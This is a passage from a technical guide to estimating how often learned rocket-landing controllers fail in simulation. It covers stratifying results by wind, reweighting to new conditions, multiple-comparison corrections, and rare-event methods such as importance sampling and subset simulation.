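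Checking the fit offers limited protection, because no test of fit can detect failures that the sample doesn't include. In the disturbance-free study, 20 landings in 100,000 missed the pad, so a sample of 88 would contain none of them 98% of the time, and its results might look perfectly normal. The plan's conclusion that this policy fails less than 0.5% of the time would still be correct. But extrapolating the same curve further to estimate the actual failure rate would give the figure that was 50 times too low.

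Johnson and White's procedure is suitably cautious. The tester starts with the plan that counts failures and uses a fitted distribution only if that plan needs too many runs. If several distributions fit acceptably, the tester uses the plan least likely to accept the system. If none fits, there is no valid plan for that budget.

Another option is to fit only the tail. Hanson and Beard suggest fitting the most extreme 10% of results when the data aren't normal. They consider fitted distributions useful when the allowed failure rate is around one in a million and only a few thousand runs are possible, though they warn of significant uncertainty. A common choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far results exceed a high threshold $u$:

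$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $s$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. The tail has a definite end if $\xi$ is negative and is long if $\xi$ is positive. With 2,000 runs, the top 10% contains 200 results, enough to estimate $\xi$ to within about ±0.14. If the estimate is zero, the value that one landing in a million exceeds could be anywhere from about $6s$ to $29s$ above the threshold. Even this range assumes that the formula holds far beyond the data.

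That assumption fails if the worst landings have a different cause from the poor ones. For example, a rocket that runs out of fuel at altitude doesn't belong to the same tail as one that drifts a little in the last second. A fitted tail is most believable when the tester has examined the worst flights and found that they went wrong in the same way as the moderately bad ones, but more severely.

### What to report

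Percentiles, like averages, should be calculated from all touchdowns. In the weather study, a miss of 13.05 units is the 95th percentile among successful landings but about the 92nd among all touchdowns. The 97th percentile among all touchdowns is off the pad.

The dangerous tail also differs between quantities. For fuel remaining it is the lower tail, so the 95th percentile describes the flights with the most fuel to spare. A low percentile of fuel remaining gives the same information as a high percentile of fuel used.

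For each quantity below, a report should give the mean, standard deviation and median, a percentile bound with its confidence level, and the worst value with the number of flights in the batch. Including the seed and full terminal state of the worst flights lets others replay them and check whether the same flight was worst on several measures.

| Quantity | Tail that matters | Also report |
|---|---|---|
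| Position | Largest distance from the pad centre | Mean and standard deviation of the signed offset along each axis; direction of the largest misses |
| Downward speed | Fastest touchdown | Tilt in the same episode, since a tilted landing may load one leg first |
| Horizontal speed | Fastest drift in any direction | Signed mean along each axis, to reveal a constant drift |
| Attitude | Largest tilt from vertical | Signed pitch and roll; rotation rate; whether the rocket was drifting in the direction of its tilt |
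| Fuel | Least fuel remaining | Number of empty tanks, including those in crashes and timeouts; number of landings below the required reserve |

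## Breaking the result down by starting state and conditions

An overall failure rate is an average over all the conditions in the test batch, so it depends on how common the batch makes each one. If band $b$ (a range of wind speeds, for example) makes up a share $\pi_b$ of the episodes and has failure rate $p_b$, then

$$p = \sum_b \pi_b\, p_b.$$

The failure rates within the bands are usually more useful to an operator, because they show when it is safe to land.

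### Weather and starting state

In the weather landing study, Chowdhury and Joshi sort the 100,000 episodes by severity level:

| Weather severity | Episodes | Success | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calm) | 15,218 | 98.84% | 5% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 17,059 | 98.82% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 16,936 | 99.08% | 5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 16,825 | 99.01% | 5% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 17,097 | 96.32% | 19% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 16,865 | 88.07% | 60% |

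The most severe band contains 17% of the episodes and 60% of the failures. This band's success rate is still an average, because success falls from 91.24% at severities between 0.8 and 0.9 to 84.93% above 0.9.

Weather doesn't fully explain the gap between the two landing studies. Even in calm episodes, the weather policy failed 1.16% of the time, nearly 60 times the disturbance-free policy's rate of 0.02%, although it started from the same range and had looser pass conditions. The calm episodes still include air resistance, which may explain part of the difference. Training for bad weather may also have made the policy less precise, or this particular training run may have gone badly. With only one network of each kind, there is no way to tell.

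Sorting the same episodes by mean wind speed separates the failures more sharply:

| Mean wind (units/frame) | Episodes | Success | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,218 | 98.84% | 5% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 25,937 | 98.91% | 8% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 25,938 | 99.00% | 8% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 19,771 | 97.44% | 15% |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 10,145 | 88.54% | 35% |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 2,991 | 68.10% | 29% |

In the strongest winds, almost a third of the landings fail. Because only 3% of the landings in the batch have winds this strong, these failures lower the overall success rate by just one percentage point.

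The starting state matters much less. Success falls from 97.24% for the nearest fifth of starting distances to 95.83% for the farthest. It rises from 95.88% for the lowest starts to 97.28% for the highest, and from 95.89% for the fastest initial descents to 97.34% for the slowest. These differences are too large to be sampling error, which is about 0.2 points for the distance comparison. Chowdhury and Joshi warn that such comparisons do not separate the effect of the starting state from that of the disturbances. However, the simulator appears to draw the start independently of the weather, so near and far starts should have almost the same mix of weather.

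### Applying the results to a different mix

With failure rates for each band, a reader can estimate the overall rate for a different mix of conditions. If the new shares are $\pi'_b$, the new failure rate is

$$p' = \sum_b \pi'_b\, p_b.$$

Suppose a landing site has such bad weather that half its flights fall in each of the two most severe bands. The expected success rate is then

$$0.5 \times 96.32\% + 0.5 \times 88.07\% \approx 92.2\%.$$

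The failure rate is 7.8%, more than twice the published figure, with the same policy and no new simulations. The sampling error is about 0.14 percentage points, but the calculation assumes that conditions within each band are distributed as they were in the test. If all the flights in the top band had a severity above 0.9, the failure rate would be 9.4%.

Weighting each episode separately avoids this assumption. Let $d(x)$ and $d'(x)$ be the probability densities of conditions $x$ in the test and at the new site, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The estimate is

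$$\hat p' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,(1 - Y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{d'(x)}{d(x)}.$$

An episode whose conditions are three times as likely at the new site as in the test batch gets a weight of three. Weighting can make a large batch much less informative. If every flight at the new site met winds above 1.2 units per frame, only 2,991 of the 100,000 episodes would count. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger samples, and that errors in estimating the weights add error to the result. For a landing site, the weights would have to come from weather records, which may include few days of extreme wind.

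### A bound without the full distribution

If the tester doesn't know the new distribution but can argue that no set of conditions, however small, becomes more than $c$ times as likely, the earlier bound $p' \le c\,p$ still applies. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proves that this limit is equivalent to $w(x) \le c$ almost everywhere.

The top severity band provides a check. If all flights fell in this band and were distributed within it as in the test, each of its conditions would become $1/0.16865 \approx 5.9$ times as likely. The bound on the failure rate would be

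$$5.93 \times 3.344\% \approx 19.8\%,$$

and the observed rate in the band is 11.9%. The bound is higher because it allows for every failure in the batch to come from the top band, when only 60% did. For a safety claim, the tester should multiply $c$ by the upper confidence bound on $p$, not by the observed rate.

The failure rate also has a lower bound if every condition keeps at least some fixed fraction of its old probability. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes the common assumption that the ratio of new to old probability lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 2$, the weather policy's failure rate would be between about 1.7% and 6.7%, ignoring sampling error.

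The bound fails if the new site has conditions with zero probability in the test. KTH's *Importance Sampling & Stratified Sampling*, a set of lecture slides, gives the corresponding rule for reweighting: every value that can occur in the target population must also be possible in the sampled one. If a share $q$ of flights meets untested conditions, all of them might fail. The best available bound is then

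$$p' \le q + (1-q)\,c\,p,$$

where $c$ now applies only to the remaining flights. For the disturbance-free policy, with its 0.02% failure rate, putting just 1% of flights outside the tested conditions raises the bound to about 1.02% even if nothing else changes.

A combination of conditions can also have zero probability even when each value is within its tested range. In the weather study, wind speed and turbulence both scale with severity. Turbulence above 0.2 requires a severity above 0.8, and at that severity the mean wind is at least 0.48 units per frame. The batch therefore has thousands of flights with strong turbulence and thousands with a light mean wind, but none with both.

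### Thin coverage in the corners

Combinations of extreme values are rare even when the variables are independent. With six independent, uniformly distributed variables, the chance that all six lie in their worst tenth is

$$0.1^6 = \text{one in a million}.$$

If a particular kind of start occurs in about one episode in a million, a batch of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing none. A tester would need about three million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

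The weather study has the same problem with only four variables. The rocket has the farthest to go and the least time to get there, in the worst wind, when it starts in the farthest tenth of distances, the lowest tenth of heights and the fastest tenth of descents, with wind above 1.2 units per frame. The batch should contain about three such flights.

If the six variables are independent, a policy that always failed in the six-variable corner would add only one in a million to the failure rate. But the corner could be far more common in real flights if an earlier error made the rocket arrive far away, low and fast at the same time. In the extreme case where all six variables rose and fell together, a tenth of all flights would start there, 100,000 times as many as in the test, even though each variable on its own would still have the distribution the tester specified. The density-ratio bound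 would then be useless, because multiplying even a 0.02% failure rate by 100,000 gives more than 100%.

Spreading the samples more evenly does little to increase coverage of rare combinations of conditions. Latin hypercube sampling cuts each variable's range into as many equal slices as there are episodes and puts one episode in each slice. *ROBOGATE* (2026) used it for 20,000 simulated tests of two robot arms. With 100,000 episodes, exactly 10,000 fall in the worst tenth of each variable. But the basic method pairs the slices of different variables at random, so the expected number of episodes with all six variables in their worst tenth is still 0.1. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, takes its starting states from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly through the whole space, to make its estimate of average success less variable, but even a precise average gives little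 information about a region that contains a millionth of the distribution.

The simplest remedy is to run extra episodes in the corners that worry engineers. A thousand flights with all six variables in their worst tenths take 1% of the main batch's computing time and are enough to estimate the failure rate there to within about three percentage points. The tester should report these results separately or give them their proper weight of one in a million in the overall failure rate. Extra episodes help only in corners that somebody has thought of, and finding the others requires a search.

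### Choosing the bands and sharing out the episodes

It makes sense to base the bands on what is known before the flight. For launch vehicles, Hanson and Beard recommend separate Monte Carlo runs for a heavy, slow vehicle and a light, fast one, and for different launch months. Each run varies only what is still unknown on launch day. If a single run combined all these cases, a limit that covered 99.865% of its results might cover a much smaller share of the heavy, slow vehicle's flights.

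By this standard, wind speed is a better choice than severity, a simulator setting that nobody can measure at a landing site. An operator could call off landings when the mean wind exceeded 0.9 units per frame. In the weather study, this rule would have canceled 13% of flights and avoided 63% of the failures, and 98.6% of the remaining flights would have succeeded. The real benefit would be smaller if the wind changed after the measurement.

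Stratified sampling guarantees enough episodes in each band. As Mascagni, in *General Principles of Monte Carlo*, describes it, the tester breaks the range into pieces and runs ordinary Monte Carlo on each. For an overall rate, the tester then weights each band's result by its true share $\pi_b$. The variance of this estimate is

$$\sum_b \frac{\pi_b^2\, p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of episodes in band $b$. *Variance Reduction Methods* traces the best allocation to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on surveys. As *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) explains, it makes $n_b$ proportional to the band's share times its standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)}$ for a pass-or-fail outcome. For the six wind bands and 100,000 episodes, the options compare as follows:

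| Allocation | Episodes in strongest wind | Standard error there | Standard error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as published | 2,991 | 0.85 points | 0.057 points |
| Neyman | about 9,500 | 0.48 points | 0.046 points |
| Equal | 16,667 | 0.36 points | 0.048 points |

Equal allocation estimates the overall rate nearly as well as Neyman allocation and estimates the rate in the strongest winds better. It also doesn't require the tester to guess the failure rates in advance. Without the weights, though, the equal batch would give a success rate of about 91.8%, which would be a badly wrong estimate of the overall rate.

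Filling the bands takes very little computation, because the tester draws conditions from the full distribution and simulates only those whose band is not yet full. Some software can also assign values by run number. An example in NASA's documentation steps a variable through ten values between 20 and 42.5, using the remainder after dividing the run number by ten, so each value gets the same number of runs. But if a second variable uses the same remainder, the two always change together, and most of their combinations never occur.

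### False findings from many subgroups

A tester who checks enough subgroups will find some that look bad by chance. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) points out that the danger is greatest in small samples, where most subgroups contain few examples.

With only 20 failures, the disturbance-free study could support very little of this kind of analysis, and Chowdhury and Joshi give no breakdown for it. Suppose someone split each of the eight starting variables into fifths and found nine of the 20 failures in a single fifth, where four would be expected. Even a cluster that large could be chance, because at least one of the 40 fifths would contain nine or more failures about a third of the time if the starting state had no effect.

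Fixing the list of subgroups before the test limits the problem. *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox, recommends comparing each subgroup with the cases outside it instead of every pair of subgroups, which reduces the number of tests. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With $m$ tests, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails.

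There is only weak evidence that success rates really differ among the four mildest weather bands. The largest of the six pairwise differences is between severities of 0 to 0.2, where success was 98.82%, and 0.2 to 0.4, where it was 99.08%. Taken alone, this difference has a p-value of about 0.017, but multiplying by six to correct for the number of comparisons gives about 0.10. The drop in the top band is so large that no such correction would matter.

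Searching the results for bad subgroups is still useful for finding leads. Restrepo, McCall and Hurtado, in *Tool for Rapid Analysis of Monte Carlo Simulations*, present software that shows spacecraft engineers which regions of the data cause particular failures. Any region found this way needs to be tested on different episodes. *SubROC* (2025) searches one half of a dataset and tests its findings on the other half. A tester with a simulator can do better by running a few thousand new episodes inside the suspicious region.

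When failures are too rare to compare, engineers can temporarily tighten the pass conditions. Pressburger, Hoelscher and colleagues did this in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Orion GNC* because the maturing flight software for NASA's Orion capsule produced too few failures to analyse. They tightened the requirements until 10% to 30% of the runs failed, then plotted the success rate against each of hundreds of inputs, with confidence intervals that widen where runs are few. They acknowledge that a trend under the stricter limit doesn't always hold under the real one. It might not hold for the disturbance-free policy. A miss limit of about 9.6 units would fail roughly a tenth of that policy's landings, but these failures would mostly come from ordinary scatter, and the 20 real failures probably had another cause.

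### What a regression can and cannot separate

Sorting results by one variable at a time can mislead when several vary together. In the weather study, success falls from 97.76% with no command delay to 88.27% with a delay of two frames, but long delays are also more common at high severity, where success is low anyway. The 11.7% failure rate with a two-frame delay is almost the same as the rate for the whole top severity band. The figures would look much the same if two-frame delays occurred only in that band and did no harm.

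A logistic regression tries to separate such effects by fitting all the variables together:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

If each $x_j$ is measured in standard deviations, $e^{\beta_j}$ is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of success change when $x_j$ rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay fixed. Chowdhury and Joshi report these values, among others:

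| Variable | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wind speed | 0.244 | 0.228 to 0.260 |
| Wind-shear exponent | 1.453 | 1.399 to 1.508 |
| Starting height | 1.210 | 1.167 to 1.255 |
| Starting distance | 0.839 | 0.809 to 0.871 |
| Gust amplitude | 1.172 | 1.097 to 1.252 |
| Command delay | 0.970 | 0.940 to 1.000 |
| Turbulence | 0.960 | 0.903 to 1.021 |

The effect of command delay almost disappears, as expected if severity caused most of the pattern. Wind speed has by far the strongest association, and a simpler comparison supports this. The simulator appears to calculate wind and turbulence by multiplying severity by an independent random factor between 0.4 and 1.0, with a different scale for each. The top fifth of each range therefore contains the same mix of severities, all above 0.8, but the failure rate there is 31.9% for wind and 15.0% for turbulence.

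The result for wind shear also makes physical sense. With a larger exponent, the wind weakens more towards the ground, which makes the rocket's final approach easier. At pad height, the wind is 73% of its reference speed with the smallest exponent and 39% with the largest.

The odds ratio for gusts is harder to believe, because it implies that stronger gusts help the rocket land. This may happen because the model assumes that equal increases in wind multiply the odds of success by the same factor, while in the data the odds barely change up to a wind of 0.6 and then fall steeply. Gust amplitude rises with wind speed at first and then levels off, because severity can't exceed 1. A positive coefficient for gusts and a steeper negative one for wind therefore let the model roughly fit the pattern in the data.

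The model can't separate some effects. Sensor noise depends on severity, and if it has no random factor of its own, any harm it does will show up in the coefficients of wind, turbulence or other variables that rise with severity. The random factors let wind and turbulence vary somewhat independently, but their correlation is still about 0.86. Chowdhury and Joshi therefore describe the coefficients as associations, not causes. They also caution that they fitted and assessed the model on the same episodes. With over 3,000 failures and relatively few variables, this probably matters less than the correlations and the model's shape.

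A model of this kind is also least reliable when several conditions are extreme at once. The combined odds ratios for distance, height and descent speed suggest that the worst starts multiply the odds of failure by about 2.6, which would mean a failure rate of roughly 55% in the strongest winds. This estimate assumes that the effects multiply, but a rocket that starts far away, low and fast in a strong wind may have no way to reach the pad. Pressburger and colleagues check for such interactions by comparing the success rate for each pair of inputs with what the two separate effects would predict. They also warn that linear correlation can miss a U-shaped effect. In one of their examples, failures were concentrated at both ends of the range of launch months.

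To separate the causes properly, the tester needs a batch in which the disturbances vary independently. The tester could switch wind and the other disturbances on or off separately, giving four combinations with 25,000 episodes each. If both together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, they would be interacting. Giving each family of disturbances its own random severity would cover more combinations, including the turbulent days with light wind that the original batch leaves out.

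## Finding failures that random sampling misses

Most randomly sampled episodes begin from starts that the policy handles easily. When failures are rare, a tester can learn more from the same computing time by simulating difficult starts more often, if they can be identified.

### The cost of plain sampling

Let $C_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the average of $N$ independent episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

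$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and the expected number of failures is $Np$. If the policy fails once in a million flights, that means 100 million episodes, or 155 years of simulated flight at 49 seconds each. For a rate of one in a billion, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 100 billion episodes. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure, so measuring a rate of one in a million takes over 30 times as many episodes.

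### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each episode, random testing needs $1/p$ episodes on average to produce the first failure, and about 100 times as many to measure the failure rate with a 10% relative error. Finding one failure, which researchers call falsification, is often useful even without measuring the rate, because the engineer can replay the flight, work out what went wrong and add similar starting conditions to the training.

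A failure found by deliberate search gives little information about how often the policy fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. An estimate of the failure rate has to include every kind of failure in proportion to its probability.

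The tester can at least get a lower bound on the overall failure rate by running more episodes around the failure. If the surrounding region has a probability of 0.001% under $D$ and 80% of its starts fail, the overall rate is at least 0.0008%. The true rate could be much higher, because this figure leaves out failures elsewhere.

### A learned predictor of failure

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a second neural network to predict which starting conditions a policy will fail from. They tried it on two simulated tasks. In the first, the policy drives a racing car and fails if it hits a wall, and the starting condition is the shape of the track. In the second, the policy keeps a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and fails if the body falls over. A typical humanoid policy, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000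 episodes. Even 300,000 random tests would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

Training a predictor requires examples of failures, and a policy this reliable produces hardly any. Uesato and colleagues got their examples from earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. During training, they logged each episode's start and outcome, how far training had progressed, and the amount of random variation in the commands. They discarded the earliest episodes, when the policy failed very often, and trained the predictor on the rest. To search for a failure of the final policy, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from $D$, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

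They tested five policies for each task and reported the median results:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time to find a failure, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
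| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The savings in time are much smaller than the savings in episodes, mostly because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the method on a trained car-braking controller. Over ten searches, random testing took 30,298 episodes on average to find a failure, and the predictor took 24. They also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the starting conditions of known failures and drew new ones from it, which cut the average to six. But they found that the predictor's quality varied a lot with the training process, because a policy doesn't improve steadily and its earlier failures may predict its later ones poorly.

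The method therefore depends on the final policy failing in similar places to the earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues explain this with an idealised case in which the probability of failure is a product,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of start $x$ and $h$ is the overall weakness of version $\theta$. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples for learning $g$. The predictor may badly misjudge $h$ for the final policy, but this does no harm, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change which start ranks highest.

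If the product form doesn't hold, the predictor can be worse than random testing. Suppose early versions of a landing policy crash from low starts because they brake too late. Training fixes this, and the few remaining failures come from distant starts with an unusual tilt. The predictor would keep selecting low starts, and the policy would land every time. Random testing would include some distant starts.

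A predictor for the disturbance-free landing policy would also have much less data than those of Uesato and colleagues, who trained theirs on the last 150,000 driving episodes and 200,000 humanoid episodes. The landing policy's training took 14.5 million decisions, or about 14,700 flights of the length seen in testing. The first two training stages also covered other tasks from other starting conditions, so their failures would be of limited use.

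### Importance sampling

Counting failures among deliberately chosen starts would greatly overstate the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. The tester draws starts from a proposal distribution with density $q$, chosen to produce more failures than the original density $d$, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)\,C_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{q(x)}.$$

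The formula is the same as for reweighting a finished batch to a new landing site, but here the tester chooses the sampling distribution in advance. The estimate is correct on average because the $q$ in the weight cancels the $q$ in the sampling:

$$\int q(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x)\,dx = \int d(x)\,C(x)\,dx = p.$$

This requires $q$ to be above zero at every failing start that $D$ can produce.

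In the earlier example of a policy that fails only when it starts in a 0.1 m strip at 1,200 m, $p$ is 0.0002. Suppose the tester suspects trouble near 1,200 m and draws half the starts from the full 500 m range and half from between 1,190 and 1,210 m. The density in the strip rises from 0.002 to 0.026 per metre, so failures become 13 times as common and each one gets a weight of 1/13. Reaching a 10% relative error now takes about 38,000 episodes instead of 500,000.

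The ideal proposal would draw only failing starts, but constructing it requires knowing which starts fail, so testers approximate it with a learned predictor. If gusts make the outcome random, each start has its own failure probability $f(x)$, and the variance of the estimate depends on $\int d(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)\,dx$. Uesato and colleagues show that the best proposal is proportional to $d(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. They draw a start from $D$ and simulate it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the predictor's value for $f$; otherwise they draw another. To estimate the overall failure probability, they sum $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ over the failures, divide by the number of simulated episodes, and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over many draws from $D$. That average takes little computation because it needs no simulation.

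This method needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random sampling. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires accounting for all the failures.

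Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions still had no failures, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

Random disturbances during the flight make the weights harder to control. If the proposal changes the disturbance at every time step, the weight of the whole flight is the product of one factor per step, so small errors compound. If each factor is 5% too large over 200 steps, the weight is too large by a factor of about 17,000. Delecki and colleagues therefore train a network to choose the distribution of each disturbance from the current state of the vehicle. They tested this method on four simulated systems that fail between two and seven times in 100,000 episodes. They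 do not describe any of these systems as a learned controller.

One of these systems steers an F-16 away from the ground. With 50,000 episodes per test, the average error in the estimated failure rate was 74% for random sampling and 9% for the trained proposal. Random sampling would need about 1.2 million episodes, roughly 24 times as many, to match the proposal's accuracy. The proposal also showed how the system fails, by adding errors to the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

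### When the proposal misses a group of failures

Suppose a policy has two separate groups of failing starts, A and B, each with a probability of 0.01% under $D$, so the true failure rate is 0.02%. The tester knows only about A and chooses a proposal that draws starts from A 10% of the time and from B once in ten million episodes. A failure in A then has a weight of 0.001, and a failure in B a weight of 1,000.

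In a test of 10,000 episodes, about 1,000 starts come from A, and there is a 99.9% chance that none come from B. In that case, the estimate is about 0.01%, half the true rate, with an apparent relative error of only 3%. In the other 0.1% of tests, one failure in B raises the estimate to about 10%, which is 500 times too high. The average over all possible tests equals the true rate even though almost every individual test is wrong. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same danger for a proposal centred on one of two failure regions. Its remedy is a mixture with a component for each region, but this requires finding every region first.

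Corso and colleagues saw this problem when they tested a rule-based controller that balances a pendulum under random torques. The pendulum can fall left or right, and the true failure rate was 1.96 in 100,000. They trained a proposal using a single normal distribution whose centre and width depended on the pendulum's state, and repeated the test ten times with 50,000 episodes each. The estimates averaged 0.96 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 0.04, because the proposal tended to find falls in only one direction. With two proposals, each free to specialise in one direction, the estimates were only 4% too low on average but their spread was six times as large, so comparing spreads alone would have favoured the less accurate method.

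The cross-entropy method can fail in the same way. It starts with a batch of random episodes, keeps those that came closest to failure and fits a proposal distribution to them. It then draws the next batch from that distribution and repeats the process. In Delecki and colleagues' pendulum tests, its proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates averaged 54% below the true rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) adds that the method wastes most of its samples and becomes numerically unstable when there are many random variables.

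Drawing some of the episodes from $D$ itself limits how much a single episode can distort the estimate. Dietrich and colleagues use a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the episodes comes from the targeted proposal and the rest from $D$, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in the example above, the maximum weight is 2, and a single failure in B can no longer make the estimate badly wrong. But the 5,000 episodes from $D$ still have a 61% chance of containing no failure in B.

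The tester also needs a different confidence bound, because the binomial formula doesn't apply to weighted results. Dietrich and colleagues use

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,w_{\max},$$

which holds with confidence $1-\beta$, where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. The last term allows for failures that the test may have missed. If the mixed test finds failures only in A, the 95% upper bound is about 0.18%, nine times the true rate. Drawing all 10,000 episodes from $D$ would typically produce two failures, and the binomial bound would be 0.063%. Importance sampling can therefore give a more precise-looking estimate and a weaker guarantee from the same number of episodes.

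In a test on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, Dietrich and colleagues got an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.38% from a million weighted episodes and 1.43% from a million plain ones. The true rate was about 1.37%. Weighting helped little because failures were already common and the region they had learned to target left out some of the failures.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor must have covered all the important failures, because otherwise the weights would have made the estimates very unstable. They could check this against failure rates measured over 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. Without such measurements, stable estimates are weak evidence of coverage, as the pendulum example shows.

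### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of more common events. It needs a score that measures how close each episode came to failing, such as miss distance. Let $F_1$ be the set of episodes that miss by more than a modest distance, $F_2$ the part of $F_1$ that misses by more than a larger distance, and so on until $F_6$, the actual failures. Then

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_6 \mid F_5).$$

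If each factor is 0.1, the product is one in a million, although no stage has to estimate a probability smaller than 0.1. For a policy that misses a 16-unit pad once in a million flights, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Episodes come from | Distance exceeded by the worst tenth | Probability under $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of $D$ | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | misses above 9.6 | 11.7 | 0.01 |
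| 3 | misses above 11.7 | 13.2 | 0.001 |
| 4 | misses above 13.2 | 14.4 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | misses above 14.4 | 15.3 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | misses above 15.3 | 16.0 | 0.000001 |

The tester first runs an ordinary batch of 1,000 episodes and uses the 100 worst misses to set the first threshold, 9.6 units. To get more episodes above that threshold, the tester slightly changes the start of one of those 100 episodes and simulates it again. If the new miss is still above 9.6 units, the next change begins from the new start. If not, the old episode counts again and the tester tries another change. When some starts are more probable than others under $D$, the rule also rejects some moves towards less probable starts. Extending each of the 100 starts into a chain of ten gives 1,000 episodes for the second stage, 900 of them new, and the worst 100 set the next threshold. In the last stage, the tester counts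 the share of episodes with misses beyond 16 units.

The six stages take 5,500 episodes. If all the episodes were independent, the relative error would be

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{1-0.1}{0.1 \times 1000}} \approx 23\%.$$

Reducing the error to 10% would take 5,400 episodes per stage, or about 30,000 new simulations in total. The real error is larger because neighbouring episodes in a chain resemble each other. But even if this quadrupled the variance, about 120,000 episodes would give the same precision as 100 million randomly sampled ones.

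These savings depend on the score leading towards the failures. In the disturbance-free landing study, the 20 failures probably had a different cause from ordinary scatter. A first stage of 1,000 episodes would have an 82% chance of including no failing starts. The chains could then reach those starts only if nearby starts also landed unusually far from the centre. Otherwise the thresholds would follow the ordinary scatter outwards, and the estimate would be far too low.

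According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), too few episodes per stage can also make the result very inaccurate. The result has a small bias because the episodes from one stage serve as starting points for the next, but this bias shrinks with more episodes per stage. When episodes include weather, the tester has to change the gusts gradually by adjusting the underlying random numbers. Changing the seed would produce completely different gusts, so the new episode might have nothing in common with the old one.

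Uesato and colleagues didn't use subset simulation or the cross-entropy method because they recorded only whether an episode failed, which doesn't show how close a successful episode came to failing. Sometimes a tester can define the stages of subset simulation without measuring that distance. Bisgaard, Hewing and Domahidi (2021), in *A Risk Analysis Framework for Real-Time Control Systems*, studied control software that solves an optimisation problem at every step and sometimes finds no solution. If there is time for ten attempts, the software fails only when all ten do, so the stages are that the first attempt fails, the first two fail, and so on. Bisgaard and colleagues say it is feasible to estimate probabilities as small as $10^{-15}$ this way.

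### Searching for the worst start

A tester who only wants to find a failure can treat the search as an optimisation problem and look for the start with the largest miss distance $m(x)$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in S} m(x),$$

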